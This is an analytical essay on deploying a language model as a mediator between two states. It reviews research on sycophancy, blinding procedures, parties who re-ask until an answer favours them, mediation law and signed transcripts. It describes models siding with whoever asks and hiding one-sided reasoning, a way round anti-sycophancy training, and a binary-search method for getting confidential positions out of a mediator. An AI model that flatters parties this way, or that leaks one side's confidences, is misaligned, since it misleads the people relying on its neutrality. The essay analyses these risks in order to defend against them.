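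To catch this mediator, the operator has to compare the shares of all the verdicts. Adding *p* and *q*, the shares of runs in which each party hears its own view confirmed, is not enough, because both are zero here and their sum is therefore below 1.

Biases that cancel out on average can also be exploited. If a mediator favoured the asker on inspections and disfavoured it on compensation, a party that knew this would ask about inspections as itself and about compensation as its opponent.

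### What happens when a model knows whose side is whose

Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, measured the bias in disputes where the model could read both sides' accounts. Their 60 disputes include quarrels over an overhanging tree, an inheritance and the custody of children. Each has two paragraphs that tell the same facts from opposite points of view. Every prompt contained both paragraphs, one labeled as the user's side and the other as "their" side, and asked the model to choose "You" or "Them". Swapping the labels and the order of the paragraphs produced four versions of each dispute, or 240 prompts. The rest of the text was identical, so after averaging over the two orders, only the labels could explain a difference in the model's choices.

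Christian and Mazor measured models' preferences in logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities for the next word. Each logit that one answer gains over another multiplies its relative odds by about 2.7. Marking a position as the user's shifted preference towards it by an average of 16.10 logits in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and 9.34 in GPT-4.1.

If GPT-4.1 would otherwise be undecided between two neighbours, even the smaller shift of 9.34, centred on that point, makes it side about 99% of the time with whichever neighbour is asking. The one-word format probably exaggerates the effect, since the model can't answer that both neighbours have a point. Qwen leaned towards the user in all 60 disputes, while GPT-4.1 leaned against the user in a minority of them.

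Instructions did not solve the problem. Christian and Mazor told the models not to be sycophantic, to ignore the fact that one party was the user, or to answer as if they didn't know which party that was. Qwen's shift stayed above 11 logits with all three instructions. GPT-4.1 still shifted towards the user by between 2.5 and 6.6 logits with the last two instructions, and when told not to be sycophantic, it shifted against the user by 5.94 logits. An operator who added that instruction to the system prompt and tested only for bias towards the user would have wrongly concluded that it worked.

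Giving a model a redacted copy of a text doesn't undo the effect of having seen the original. In a companion experiment on race and gender, Christian and Mazor gave the same models yes/no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. In one condition, the conversation contained the full description followed by a redacted copy, and the user asked the model to judge only the copy. The systematic preference for particular groups was no longer detectable. But GPT-4.1's individual answers differed by an average of 7.25 logits from those it gave when it saw only redacted text, compared with 3.85 when it simply judged the full description. The operator therefore has to remove the identifying information before the judging model sees the text.

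Christian and Mazor did this with a blinded copy, a fresh instance of the same model that read about "Person D" and "Person Q", with letters chosen at random. They then showed the blinded copy's answer to the model that was talking to the user. GPT-4.1 followed the answer 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% when it did not. Qwen followed it 94% and 89% of the time. (The paper also gives Qwen an overall rate of 85%, which is below both figures and so cannot be their average.)

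If the blinded copy sided with the user in half of all disputes, then at these rates GPT-4.1 would side with the user in 53.5% of them and Qwen in 52.5%. That is a large improvement, though the remaining bias was statistically significant. Christian and Mazor interpret this bias as a sign that the models were sometimes "knowingly sycophantic". The models may instead have been combining the blinded answer with a leaning they already had. The operator doesn't need to settle this, because it can give the party the blinded answer directly. It also shouldn't rely on the models to seek a blinded opinion themselves. When Christian and Mazor gave them a tool for doing so, they rarely used it in these disputes, and often left out necessary information when they did.

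Both models are old, and no replication on 2026 models seems to exist. The closest evidence comes from *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026), which tested newer models on multiple-choice questions that came with an answer suggested by the user. Claude Opus 5 adopted the suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78% of the time. Half of the suggestions were correct, so not every change was a mistake, and exam questions are very different from disputes. Still, an operator can't assume that a recent model will resist a party's suggestions. Telling the models that only an independent grader would see their answers made little difference, so hiding the mediator's assessment from a party probably wouldn't remove that party's influence on it.

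### A procedure for blinding

If the judging model receives the same text whichever party asks, the probability of each verdict doesn't change, however sycophantic the model is. This holds even for a model that the operator didn't train and cannot inspect, because it only requires the input to be identical.

In the procedure below, one instance of the model talks to the parties, and a second, the assessor, sees only the blinded text and has no memory of any private session. Christian and Mazor's experiment supports using random labels and a separate assessor, and Dubois and colleagues found that rewriting assertions as questions reduces sycophancy. But nobody seems to have tested all the steps together.

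1. Collect both sides' accounts before assessing anything. The operator can do this once, at the start of the talks, or whenever a party wants an assessment. Once is better, because a new request for B's account of the inspections would tell B what A was asking about. The cost is delay, and A loses the quick private reaction that a human mediator might have given it. Each party also has to mark what the assessor may use. Anything a party said only in confidence stays out, even if it would have changed the verdict.

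2. Merge the accounts into a single statement of facts. The parties can agree on the text, or the operator can record who disputes what. An agreed text is more reliable, but it gives each side a veto, and a party with weak facts could haggle over them for weeks. A deadline helps: any point still in dispute when it passes goes into the statement as disputed. If a model drafts the statement, both parties should check it, because a slant introduced here will affect every later assessment.

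3. Replace the parties' names with random labels, and remove "we" and "our". The labels should change from run to run, because models can favour particular letters. One small model that Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, trained to ignore users' hints ended up answering "D" to 54% of questions that contained no hint. The operator must also decide whether to hide which countries are involved. Hiding them reduces the effect of any prejudice about those countries, but it also removes history that may be relevant, and the assessor may recognise a well-known dispute anyway.

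4. Turn the party's message into a fixed question about both sides' proposals. A will usually ask about twenty inspections and B about six, so a question about only one number would give the asker away. The cost to A is that it may receive an endorsement of B's figure that it never wanted. A fixed question can also miss a distinction that matters to the party, which should therefore see the wording before the assessor does.

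5. Run the question with the parties in both orders and with the labels swapped, which takes at least four runs. The extra computing is cheap compared with a delegation's time. If the verdicts differ, the operator can average them or withhold the assessment. Averaging always produces an answer, but it can turn two contradictory verdicts into a moderate one that no run supported. Withholding is more honest, but it will happen most often in close disputes, where the parties most want help.

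6. Release the assessor's answer word for word. The model that talks to the party may deliver the answer but may not revise or summarise it. The party gets a stiffer text that may not address its particular worries, and every follow-up question about the merits has to go through the procedure again. If the operator allows the conversing model to explain the answer, the explanation can be as sycophantic as any other reply, so the operator should mark it as no part of the assessment.

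For the two states, the assessor might receive this:

> State Q proposes to inspect sites in State D twenty times a year. State D proposes six. Both agree that D concealed a site four years ago, that inspectors have visited it twice since and found nothing more, and that each inspection closes a site for about three days. Q says that fewer than twenty inspections would leave the agreement unverifiable. D disputes this. Is each proposed number reasonable, too high or too low?

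The assessor can see that Q is the inspecting state, which it needs to know to judge the proposals, but it cannot see whether Q or D asked for the assessment.

### Training against sycophancy

Blinding protects only the formal assessment. The model that talks to A knows it is talking to A, and its summaries, suggestions and passing remarks can still favor A. So the operator has a reason to prefer a model trained against sycophancy.

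Consistency training comes closest to making a mediator's assessment independent of who asks. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) recorded a model's answer to a plain question. They then added a remark in which the user preferred a wrong answer, and trained the model to give its recorded answer anyway. In another version, they trained the model's internal activity, rather than its words, to match its activity on the plain question. The two versions reduced sycophancy in Gemini 2.5 Flash about equally. The method can only teach a model to repeat what it would have said without the remark, so it makes poor assessments more consistent without improving them.

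Gupta and colleagues compared four methods of this kind on two small models. All four made the models less likely to follow a user's suggestion, but the effect was about as large for correct suggestions as for wrong ones. This is a serious fault in a tutor but matters less in a mediator, because a party's unsupported opinion of its own proposal deserves little weight even when it is right.

Another of their findings is more troubling for an operator, because it means a delegation could get around such training by moving one sentence. The training examples always placed the suggestion before the question. When Gupta and colleagues moved it to the end of the prompt, two of the methods removed less than a tenth of its effect, and in one of the models a third method made the effect stronger than before training.

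Consistency training can also backfire. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports that methods that reliably reduced reward hacking (where a model games its tests) made sycophancy worse. It suggests that agreeing with the user is already a consistent strategy, so training for consistency may reinforce it. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes a newer variant of consistency training in which a teacher sees the plain question and a student sees the same question with a user's wrong suggestion added.

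Developers can also try to correct the reward model, which grades answers during training. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tried to remove the preference for agreement from five reward models, with mixed results. On one set of questions, the rate at which one model switched from a correct judgement to the user's wrong answer fell from 36.5% to 16%. On a set of mathematics problems, another model's rate rose from 75.6% to 88.7%.

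*How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), by Claude's developer Anthropic, reports sycophancy in 9% of the conversations in which people asked for such guidance, and in 25% of those about relationships. In a common form of this, Claude agreed that an absent person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account. To train Claude, Anthropic then wrote artificial conversations based on the situations that tended to produce sycophancy, such as a user criticising Claude's first assessment or supplying a lot of one-sided detail. Claude wrote two replies to each, and another instance of Claude graded them against Anthropic's written principles.

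Anthropic tested the resulting models by having them continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance. Much else had changed between the two models, and Anthropic does not claim that this training caused the improvement.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, which describes the model's safety tests, reports much less sycophancy than in Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. This is a fault of tone, and nothing indicates that Sonnet 5's verdicts turned against users. But given how GPT-4.1 reacted to a single instruction, an operator should check the verdicts too.

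Models are usually less sycophantic when they reason before answering. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* cites a comparison of 17 models in which training for reasoning made them more resistant to sycophancy. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning reduced sycophancy in most of the six older models they tested, using about 3,100 questions with a correct answer and another 3,100 without one. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that OpenAI's o3-mini had answered correctly without a suggestion, the model switched to the wrong answer 5.5% of the time when it replied directly and 1.3% when it reasoned step by step. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate rose with reasoning, from 8.1% to 17.2%.

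When the models did give in, however, their reasoning could disguise it. Feng and colleagues examined the reasoning of three open models and found that on questions without a correct answer, a sycophantic argument typically listed the advantages of the suggested option and ignored its drawbacks. The length, vocabulary and sentiment of the reasoning hardly changed. Whether twenty inspections are fair also has no settled answer, so A might receive a sober, well-organised argument for twenty, and nobody who read only that argument would notice that it was one-sided. To detect the bias, the operator would have to compare it with the argument that B received.

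Training against sycophancy can also make a model less responsive to evidence. If B produces an inspection log that contradicts the mediator's view, the mediator should change its mind. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained small open models to keep a correct answer when a user objected without giving a reason. On one set of fact-checking questions, a model gave in 33 percentage points less often after the training. But it also corrected itself 49 to 54 points less often when it started with a wrong answer and then received evidence for the right one. Training the models both to resist pressure and to accept evidence reduced this trade-off but did not eliminate it.

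Experiments by Shapira and colleagues help explain why. In two small open models with billions of weights (the numbers that training adjusts), they found the 1,000 that contributed most to sycophantic answers and set them to zero. The models became less sycophantic and kept most of their general abilities, but they also accepted fewer corrections from experts, reference works and software tools. Shapira and colleagues then repeated the search using only examples in which a model deferred to a reliable source and no user gave an opinion. About a third of the weights they found were the same. Models seem to defer to users partly through the same mechanisms that let them learn from evidence.

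This trade-off may be weaker for judgements of fairness. The evidence for it comes from factual questions, and Shapira and colleagues found no consistent link to social sycophancy, the habit of validating a user's conduct or moral views. But a mediator has to judge facts as well as fairness, and blinding avoids the trade-off entirely because it changes only the text the model reads. Blinding may also help the model take evidence into account. All four models tested by Ma and colleagues corrected themselves less often when a note appeared as the user's own claim than when it appeared as a reference, and a common statement of facts is closer to a reference.

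### What blinding cannot fix

Blinding ensures that A and B get the same answer, but that answer may be wrong if the statement of facts is incomplete or false. Merging the parties' accounts helps only if a party knows the missing fact and is willing to disclose it.

A party can also attribute its claim to an authority. Shapira and colleagues found that the 2026 models followed a false claim far more often when the prompt attributed it to a credible outside source than when it presented the claim as the user's own belief. Feng and colleagues' older models likewise deferred more to "a Stanford professor" than to the user. Claiming expertise for oneself seems to be less effective. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* cites an analysis in which such claims had a negligible effect. So A gains little by calling its delegates experts, but it may gain a lot by writing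 that "independent verification specialists recommend at least twenty inspections". Random labels don't prevent this, so whoever prepares the statement of facts has to check that the specialists exist, that they said this and that A did not pay them to say it.

Hiding who made each argument also leaves the advantage of better advocacy in place. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment measuring how far legal arguments sway models acting as judges. Models acting as advocates wrote 1,200 arguments for the two sides of 15 disputes that had divided real appeal judges. Some arguments might raise a point the judge would otherwise have missed, which plausibly improves the decision, while others might only make a familiar point more convincingly. A mediator should welcome the first kind and discount the second, but blinding filters out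 neither. The operator could rewrite each side's arguments in the same plain style and at similar length, though this would risk cutting a good point along with the rhetoric.

Finally, the text may reveal who is asking even without names. In Christian and Mazor's experiment on race and gender, GPT-4.1 never mentioned either attribute when it redacted descriptions for its blinded copy. But it left gendered pronouns in 33% of cases when told to ignore race and gender, and in 18% when asked what it would have decided without knowing them. Qwen left them in 78% and 65% of cases, respectively. A delegation's request can contain subtler clues, such as a cost estimate that only one side has seen or a term that only one government uses for the disputed sites. A party that expects to benefit from being recognized might include such clues deliberately.

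The operator can look for remaining clues to who asked by giving the blinded text to a separate model and asking it to guess which party made the request. If it guesses correctly more often than chance over many requests, the redaction is failing. Where a clue is too important to remove, the operator can have the text assessed twice, once stating that A asked and once that B did, and release the assessment only if the verdicts match. This is weaker than blinding because the assessor may infer the real asker from the clue and ignore the label.

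## Repeated requests, selective quotation and the rules that limit them

Blinding gives A and B the same chance of a favourable assessment, but it doesn't stop either of them from asking again. Since the model's answers vary from run to run, A can ask ten times, keep the most favourable answer and announce that the neutral AI mediator finds twenty inspections reasonable. The announcement would be accurate but leave out the question and the other nine answers.

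Lawyers already ask human mediators to certify that a proposal is fair, as Golann and Kimbler advise. A human mediator would remember earlier requests and find a tenth one odd, but a model that starts each session afresh has no memory of the previous nine. A party can therefore keep asking and release only a favourable answer. This can work even if the mediator isn't sycophantic, because any mediator whose answers vary enough will eventually give a favourable one, though a sycophantic mediator will usually give it sooner.

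### What one favourable answer is worth

Suppose the mediator calls a strong proposal reasonable 80% of the time and a weak one 20% of the time (figures invented to keep the arithmetic simple). One favourable answer is then four times as likely if A's proposal is strong as if it is weak, so it multiplies the odds that the proposal is strong by 4. A reader who began with even odds should now put the chance that it is strong at 80%.

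Suppose A may have asked ten times in secret and would have published any favourable answer it got. A weak case gets no favourable answer in ten tries with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so it gets at least one with probability 89%. A strong case is almost certain to get one. The published answer therefore multiplies the odds that A's case is strong by only 1/0.89, or about 1.12, and the same reader should move from 50% to 53%.

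| Requests A may have made | Chance that a weak case gets a favourable answer | Chance that a strong case does | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 80% | 4.00 |
| 2 | 36% | 96% | 2.67 |
| 3 | 49% | 99% | 2.03 |
| 5 | 67% | over 99.9% | 1.49 |
| 10 | 89% | over 99.9% | 1.12 |
| 20 | 99% | over 99.9% | 1.01 |

The first few retries cause most of the damage. Two secret retries halve the multiplier, so even a limit of three requests is too loose if A may hide the results.

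The hidden answers matter even more than the table implies. With these figures, each favourable answer multiplies the odds by 4 and each unfavourable one divides them by 4. A weak case would typically get two favourable answers out of ten, so anyone who saw all ten should divide the odds by 4⁶, or 4,096. A reader who sees only one of the favourable answers, and doesn't suspect there were others, multiplies the odds by 4 instead.

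These calculations assume that the answers are independent, meaning that for a case of a given strength, one answer doesn't help predict the next. Answers from a single model are unlikely to be fully independent, because the same training and blind spots affect them all. If the model repeated its first answer every time, ten requests would have the same effect as one, and the multiplier would stay at 4. If it repeated its first answer in half of all disputes and answered independently in the rest, ten requests would give a weak case a 55% chance of success and a strong case a 90% chance, for a multiplier of about 1.65.

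A consistent mediator is therefore harder to exploit by repetition. But A can reword its request, for example by asserting instead of asking, or by saying that it has settled on twenty. Experiments by Dubois and colleagues and by Parikh suggest that such changes make an AI more likely to agree. Rewording makes the answers vary more and pushes them in A's favour, so ten differently worded requests could give a weak case a better chance than the table shows.

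### Why readers should discount an answer that cost nothing

Economists have studied the same problem with test results in place of a mediator's answers. *Strategic Private Experimentation* (Felgenhauer and Schulte, 2014) models an interested party that runs as many tests as it likes, pays for each one, and shows a decision maker whichever results it chooses. It can hide results but can't forge them. The decision maker knows this but can't see how many tests the party ran.

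In this model, favourable results are persuasive only because the party sometimes gives up. A party with a weak case fails more often, grows pessimistic and stops testing, so a party that presents favourable results is more likely to have a strong case. If tests cost nothing, the party keeps testing until it gets the results it needs, whether its case is weak or strong, so a rational decision maker ignores them.

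One of their examples uses a test that gives the right result seven times out of eight. If winning is worth four times the cost of a test, the party gives up after one failure, and a favourable result should make the decision maker 87.5% sure, starting from even chances. If winning is worth six times the cost, the party tries a second time after a failure, and a favourable result should make the decision maker only 81% sure. If winning is worth eight times the cost or more, the party keeps testing until it succeeds, and a favourable result should not change the decision maker's estimate at all. Asking a language model a question takes a delegation perhaps a few minutes, and an arms inspection agreement is worth far more than eight times that.

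The decision maker can respond by demanding more favourable results, which makes the party more likely to give up before getting them. This doesn't help much when requests take almost no effort, because the decision maker would have to demand an enormous number of favourable results, and a news story usually quotes only one answer. Felgenhauer and Schulte also found that the same evidence is less convincing from a party with higher stakes. A charity that quotes the mediator may deserve more trust than a foreign ministry that quotes the same sentence, since the ministry has more reason to have kept asking.

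This scepticism also hurts an honest party. If A asked once and got a favourable answer, it can't show that it didn't ask nine more times. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) analyses a party that runs one public test and may then run others in secret. If readers are sufficiently unsure how many extra tests it could have run, and it could gain by hiding results, it does worse than a party able to promise to hide nothing. The problem disappears if readers know the maximum, because the party can use its remaining tests on questions that reveal nothing and publish every result, which proves that none is missing. So A has a selfish reason to accept a public limit on its requests.

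Someone other than the party needs to enforce the limit. Dai and colleagues cite a 2020 study by DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, which found that only about 41% of 4,209 clinical trials legally required to report results did so within the one-year deadline. Enforcement is easier for a mediator's operator than for a drug regulator, because every official request already passes through the operator's system.

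Felgenhauer and Loerke (2017), in *Bayesian persuasion with private experimentation*, find that when the party can design its own tests, secret testing gives the decision maker better information than public testing, although the party persuades less often. This probably doesn't apply to a mediator, because A can choose its questions but has little power to make the mediator more accurate. The result also depends on the audience drawing the right conclusion from secrecy, and newspaper readers may not know that the mediator's answers vary.

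### Officials and litigants who quote chatbots

Governments have already begun to quote chatbots in territorial disputes. In March 2025, Jay Tarriela, the Philippine coast guard's spokesperson for the South China Sea, used the social network X to ask its chatbot, Grok, whether China had any legal justification for its nine-dash line, the boundary it draws around most of that sea. Grok's answer agreed with the 2016 arbitral ruling that the line has no basis in international law, according to the Daily Tribune's *Commodore Tarriela reveals latest WPS ally*. (WPS stands for West Philippine Sea, the Philippine name for the waters the country claims.)

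This case shows an official using a chatbot as a neutral voice, but it doesn't show abuse. The answer matched the ruling, and Tarriela asked the question in public. But readers couldn't tell whether he had tried it privately first, and the newspaper called Grok an ally in its headline.

Journalists had earlier asked DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, a similar question. It answered that the Philippines had "the strongest legal claim" but that China kept de facto control "through assertive tactics". GMA Integrated News' headline, *DeepSeek says PH has 'strongest legal claim' to WPS*, includes only the part about the legal claim. The article gives the whole sentence, so the headline isn't deceptive, but a party's press office could quote the same part without the rest. The article also quotes a Philippine technology official's warning that a chatbot trained on biased data could just as well assign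 those waters to China.

Judges have objected when parties offered chatbot answers as evidence without the questions that produced them. In J.G. v. New York City Department of Education (2024), a law firm cited an answer from ChatGPT to support the hourly rates in its fee request. Judge Paul Engelmayer called this "utterly and unusually unpersuasive" and noted that the firm had not identified the inputs behind the answer. In Matter of Weber (2024), a New York case about a family trust, an expert witness had checked his damages figures with Microsoft Copilot but couldn't remember what he had typed. The judge asked Copilot a question of his own on three court computers and got three slightly different sums. He ruled that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before they offer it, so that the court can first examine its reliability.

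The three sums differed by well under 1%, so the variation hardly mattered. The judge could discover this only because he could ask the question again, which the audience for A's announcement can't do.

In October 2026, two senior Democrats in the US House of Representatives asked Donald Trump to preserve his staff's questions to chatbots as well as the answers. Their letter (House Judiciary Committee Democrats, 2026) cites press reports that Trump had asked Grok in December 2025 how Venezuelans would react to the capture of their president, Nicolás Maduro. Grok reportedly replied that many would probably celebrate, and US forces captured Maduro a few weeks later. According to The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026), there is no evidence that Grok determined the operation. This isn't a case of selective release, because Trump was taking advice in private rather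 than citing a neutral party in public. But the letter treats the questions as part of the official record, and the operator of an AI mediator should do the same from the first day, because it can't reconstruct them later.

### What mediation law covers

Mediation law restricts the use of a mediator's words in court more than their publication in newspapers. Its drafters mainly worried that a concession made in mediation would be used at trial if the talks failed.

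The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) publishes a Model Law on mediation that countries can enact. In UNCITRAL's text (2018), Article 10 makes all information relating to the mediation confidential unless the parties agree otherwise, which is broad enough to cover a statement to the press. Article 11 stops a party from relying on certain material, including the mediator's proposals, in court or arbitration. It doesn't mention the mediator's assessments, and a remark that twenty inspections are reasonable may not count as a proposal.

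States A and B could not rely on this law because it covers commercial disputes, not inspection agreements. It also defines a mediator as "a third person or persons", and a court might not extend that to software. Even where the law applies, it sets no penalty for a breach of confidentiality.

Several US states have enacted the Uniform Mediation Act. Illinois' *Uniform Mediation Act* (2004) defines a mediator as "an individual who conducts a mediation", and a mediation as a process in which the mediator helps the parties communicate and negotiate. If a language model ran the talks alone, a court could decide that no mediation had taken place and that the Act's protections did not apply. Appointing a human mediator who uses the model as a tool would probably reduce this risk, because the Act protects statements made during a mediation without specifying who must make them.

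The Act leaves it almost entirely to the parties to decide what anyone may tell the media. A bill before the Maine Legislature reproduces the Act with its drafters' notes. Section 7 forbids a mediator to send an assessment to a court that may rule on the dispute, but according to the notes it "does not constrain the parties". Section 8 makes statements in mediation confidential only as far as the parties agree or another law requires.

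The drafters tried to write a general ban on disclosure but gave up. It would have exposed ordinary people to lawsuits for talking about their mediation with friends or relatives, and each draft brought demands for more exceptions. Neither problem is serious for A and B. Their delegations are small, have lawyers and know the negotiation is sensitive, so they can accept a much stricter rule than a divorcing couple could.

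According to the drafters' notes, courts can award damages for breach of a confidentiality agreement and sometimes order compliance, but people who didn't sign the agreement usually can't enforce it. Public-records law also overrides the agreement, so A should check whether its own legislation would require it to release transcripts.

The United Nations' *Guidance for Effective Mediation* (2012) is closer to the case of two states. It advises mediators to agree ground rules with the parties, respect confidentiality and plan their public communications, but it has no rule about parties who quote the mediator. It does suggest that mediators keep the option of withdrawing if the parties negotiate in bad faith. Withdrawal would be a poor punishment for a party that came to the talks for legitimacy or delay, like those Richmond describes, because that party could still use the favourable quotation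 and blame the mediator for the collapse.

The parties therefore have to write the rule themselves. UNCITRAL's (2021) notes on organising a mediation list what a confidentiality agreement can cover, including written and oral communications, how long the duty lasts and when a party may disclose something. They also recommend binding everyone involved, including those who provide administrative support. For a mediator model, these people should include the operator's staff and any company that hosts the model and stores its conversations.

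### Rules to agree before the talks

The parties could forbid assessments altogether. UNCITRAL (2024) recommends a narrower limit in its guidelines for disputes between investors and states. Mediators should not judge the parties' past conduct, but they may help the parties weigh their own arguments. Under such a rule, a mediator could discuss how many inspections verification requires, but not whether B's concealment four years ago showed bad faith.

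If the mediator gives no assessments, A has much less to publish. But both sides lose an independent check on their expectations, which many of the mediators interviewed by Garcia Ayala and colleagues wanted from AI. The rule is also harder to enforce on a model than on a person. A sycophantic model that is barred from assessing a proposal can still call it "a constructive step", and A can quote that.

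A narrower rule allows the mediator to assess only questions that both parties have worded together. A can then no longer choose the phrasing alone, and if both parties receive the answer, neither can hide it. But B can delay a question by arguing over every word, and neither side will propose a question whose answer might embarrass it. A delegation that privately suspects its demand is excessive can no longer find out without its opponent learning the answer too.

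Limiting the number of requests keeps that private check. The operator gives each party, say, five requests, numbers them and tells both sides how many each has used. Revealing the count has a precedent in UNCITRAL's notes on organising a mediation, under which a mediator is expected to disclose that a private meeting is taking place, but not what anyone said in it. The limit has to apply to the whole delegation, or A could send five junior officials with five requests each. It should also cover related questions, or A could ask about sixteen, eighteen, twenty and twenty-two inspections and publish the highest number that passes.

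A limit on requests discourages useful questions as well as manipulative ones. A delegation allowed five requests may save them for the final week, when a bad answer can no longer change its position. Herresthal raises a similar concern about drug companies, which may run fewer trials if they have to report them all, leaving the regulator with weaker evidence.

A ban on quoting the mediator protects candour best, because a delegation can ask awkward questions without fearing that the answers will appear in a newspaper. But it also prevents honest uses. If the mediator tells B that six inspections are too few, B's negotiators might want to show this to a reluctant parliament to justify a concession. The ban also has to cover paraphrases and other claims about the mediator's views, because a minister can get most of the benefit of a quotation by telling reporters that "the mediator understands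 our position".

Under a milder rule, a party may quote the mediator only if it publishes the whole exchange and the number of requests it has made. Readers can then see if the question was slanted and judge whether the answer came on the first attempt or the ninth. The count alone isn't enough if the party may still hide the other answers, because "one of ten requests" could mean ten favourable answers or one. The disadvantage of this rule is that delegations will write every question as if the public might read it. B also has to agree to publication, because a full exchange may contain information about B that A had no right to release.

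Restrictions mostly hamper private conversation, while the danger comes mostly from publication, so the operator can set separate rules for each. Each delegation may talk to the mediator as often as it likes, but may not quote or characterise anything from those sessions. A delegation that wants something it can cite must request a formal assessment before it knows the answer, and the operator then publishes the assessment whatever the verdict.

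Publishing every verdict restores most of the evidential value. A single formal assessment multiplies the odds by 4 again, because A no longer chooses whether the public sees it. A could still rehearse in private, or on its own copy of the model, until it found a wording that worked, so the formal assessment should use the fixed question and agreed facts described earlier for blinding. If A can't choose the wording, it can learn from rehearsal only whether a request is worth the risk. A will then request assessments less often, and B may complain that it sees only those that favour A, but B can request one on the same terms.

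The operator can also settle each question once, by storing the assessment and returning the same text to anyone who asks again, unless the agreed facts have changed. Repeating a request is then useless because the answers are perfectly correlated. Storing the assessment would also preserve a bad answer, so the operator should first run the question several times and publish the majority verdict with the split. With the figures used above and nine independent runs, a weak case would win a majority about 2% of the time and a strong case about 98%, so a favourable verdict would multiply the odds that the case is strong by about 50.

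That number is optimistic because the runs can share errors, which also makes repeated asking less powerful than it looks. If the model consistently misjudges a particular dispute, all nine runs will contain nearly the same mistake, and averaging them will remove only the random variation. Readers therefore can't tell from the published split whether the case is clear or the model is consistently biased.

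Some party will eventually break the rules, so the operator needs a reply that both sides approved in advance and that reveals nothing from a private session. If A claims that the mediator supports twenty inspections, the operator can answer, "The mediator has issued no formal assessment on this question." If A quotes part of a formal assessment, the operator can point to the full text. Both delegations would learn to tell the mediator nothing if the operator punished A by publishing its private conversations, even if B would prefer that response.

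### What a signed transcript proves

The parties may disagree about what the mediator said, and either can type a convincing fake in seconds. The operator can guard against fakes with a digital signature. It keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key. Its software combines the secret key with the text of an assessment to produce a signature, and anyone can use the public key to check that the signature matches the text. If A changes "too many" to "reasonable", or even deletes a comma, the check fails.

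A valid signature shows that someone with the operator's secret key signed exactly this text. The operator should therefore sign the question, the statement of facts, the model version, the date and the full answer as a single record. If it signs only the answer, A can publish the signed answer and withhold the question.

However, valid signatures show only that the disclosed answers are genuine, not that the party has disclosed every answer it received. Lou (2023) studies a party in this position, and Lou's remedy is to require "continuous disclosure". As Dai and colleagues describe it, a party that reveals one result must also reveal every earlier one.

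The operator can make this requirement checkable by numbering the records and including in each a hash of the one before it. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and any change to the text produces a different code. If A publishes record 7, readers know that six others exist, and A can't replace them with more flattering ones. But A could still publish two early successes and leave out the three failures that followed. To expose this, the operator has to announce the latest record number at regular intervals. Both delegations should also keep the latest hash so that the operator can't rewrite the series without their noticing.

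Signatures and numbering can't reveal conversations outside the system. Party A may have rehearsed on its own copy of the model, and a dishonest operator could run a second, unrecorded mediator for a favoured party. A signature also can't show that the facts were complete or that the verdict was sound. It may even mislead the public, because people who see "cryptographically verified" next to a slanted assessment could easily think somebody has checked the reasoning.

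The operator should sign formal assessments but not private sessions. Human mediators can offer some deniability, since a party can dispute a leaked account of what it said in a closed room. A signed transcript removes that protection. If B had told the mediator in a signed session that it could accept more inspections than it had offered, a leak would give A proof that B could not plausibly deny.

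## How questions can reveal the other side's confidential position

State A may be able to find out the most inspections State B would accept by asking the mediator harmless-looking questions, even if no transcript leaks.

Suppose B has publicly offered six inspections a year but has told the mediator in confidence that it would accept eleven. A knows only that B's ceiling is somewhere from 1 to 32. If the mediator truthfully answers whether B would accept a given number, A can find the ceiling like this:

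| A asks whether B would accept | Answer | Ceilings still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | No | 1 to 16 |
| 9 | Yes | 9 to 16 |
| 13 | No | 9 to 12 |
| 11 | Yes | 11 or 12 |
| 12 | No | 11 |

Five questions are always enough, because each answer halves the possibilities and 32 halved five times is 1. B's public offer rules out ceilings below 6, but that still leaves 27 possibilities, so A may need all five questions. A wider range wouldn't protect B much, since A can search about a thousand values with ten questions and about a million with twenty. A can also stop after three answers, when it knows that the ceiling is between 9 and 12, then drop its demand for 20 and refuse to go below 9.

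A lawyer might put any one of these questions to a human mediator, and none of them asks for B's ceiling outright. A human would probably notice the pattern by the third question and give vaguer answers, but a model that starts each session afresh would miss it. Rules about publication don't help, because A doesn't want to publish what it learns. Unlimited private sessions with the mediator let each delegation probe as often as it likes.

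### Refusals, advice and proposals

The operator could forbid the mediator to say what B would accept. But a refusal can reveal as much as an answer if the mediator refuses only when the truth is sensitive. Suppose it says "no" when B would reject a number, because ruling out a number seems harmless, and otherwise declines to comment. A can then read each refusal as a yes and find B's limit with the same five questions. A could also guess exact numbers ("Is eleven their limit?") until the mediator doesn't deny one. That takes about 16 questions on average, which is tedious with a human mediator but easy with a model. A mediator inclined to please A may be especially prone to this mistake, because it will tend to answer whenever an answer looks safe.

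A can also leave B out of the question and ask, "What number should we propose next?" A mediator that uses everything both parties have told it might suggest twelve if B's ceiling is eleven, and twenty-four if it is twenty-three. The mediator hasn't stated B's ceiling, but A can infer it from the advice. The harder the mediator tries to serve A, the more closely its advice will follow B's ceiling, because A's best possible deal is at that number.

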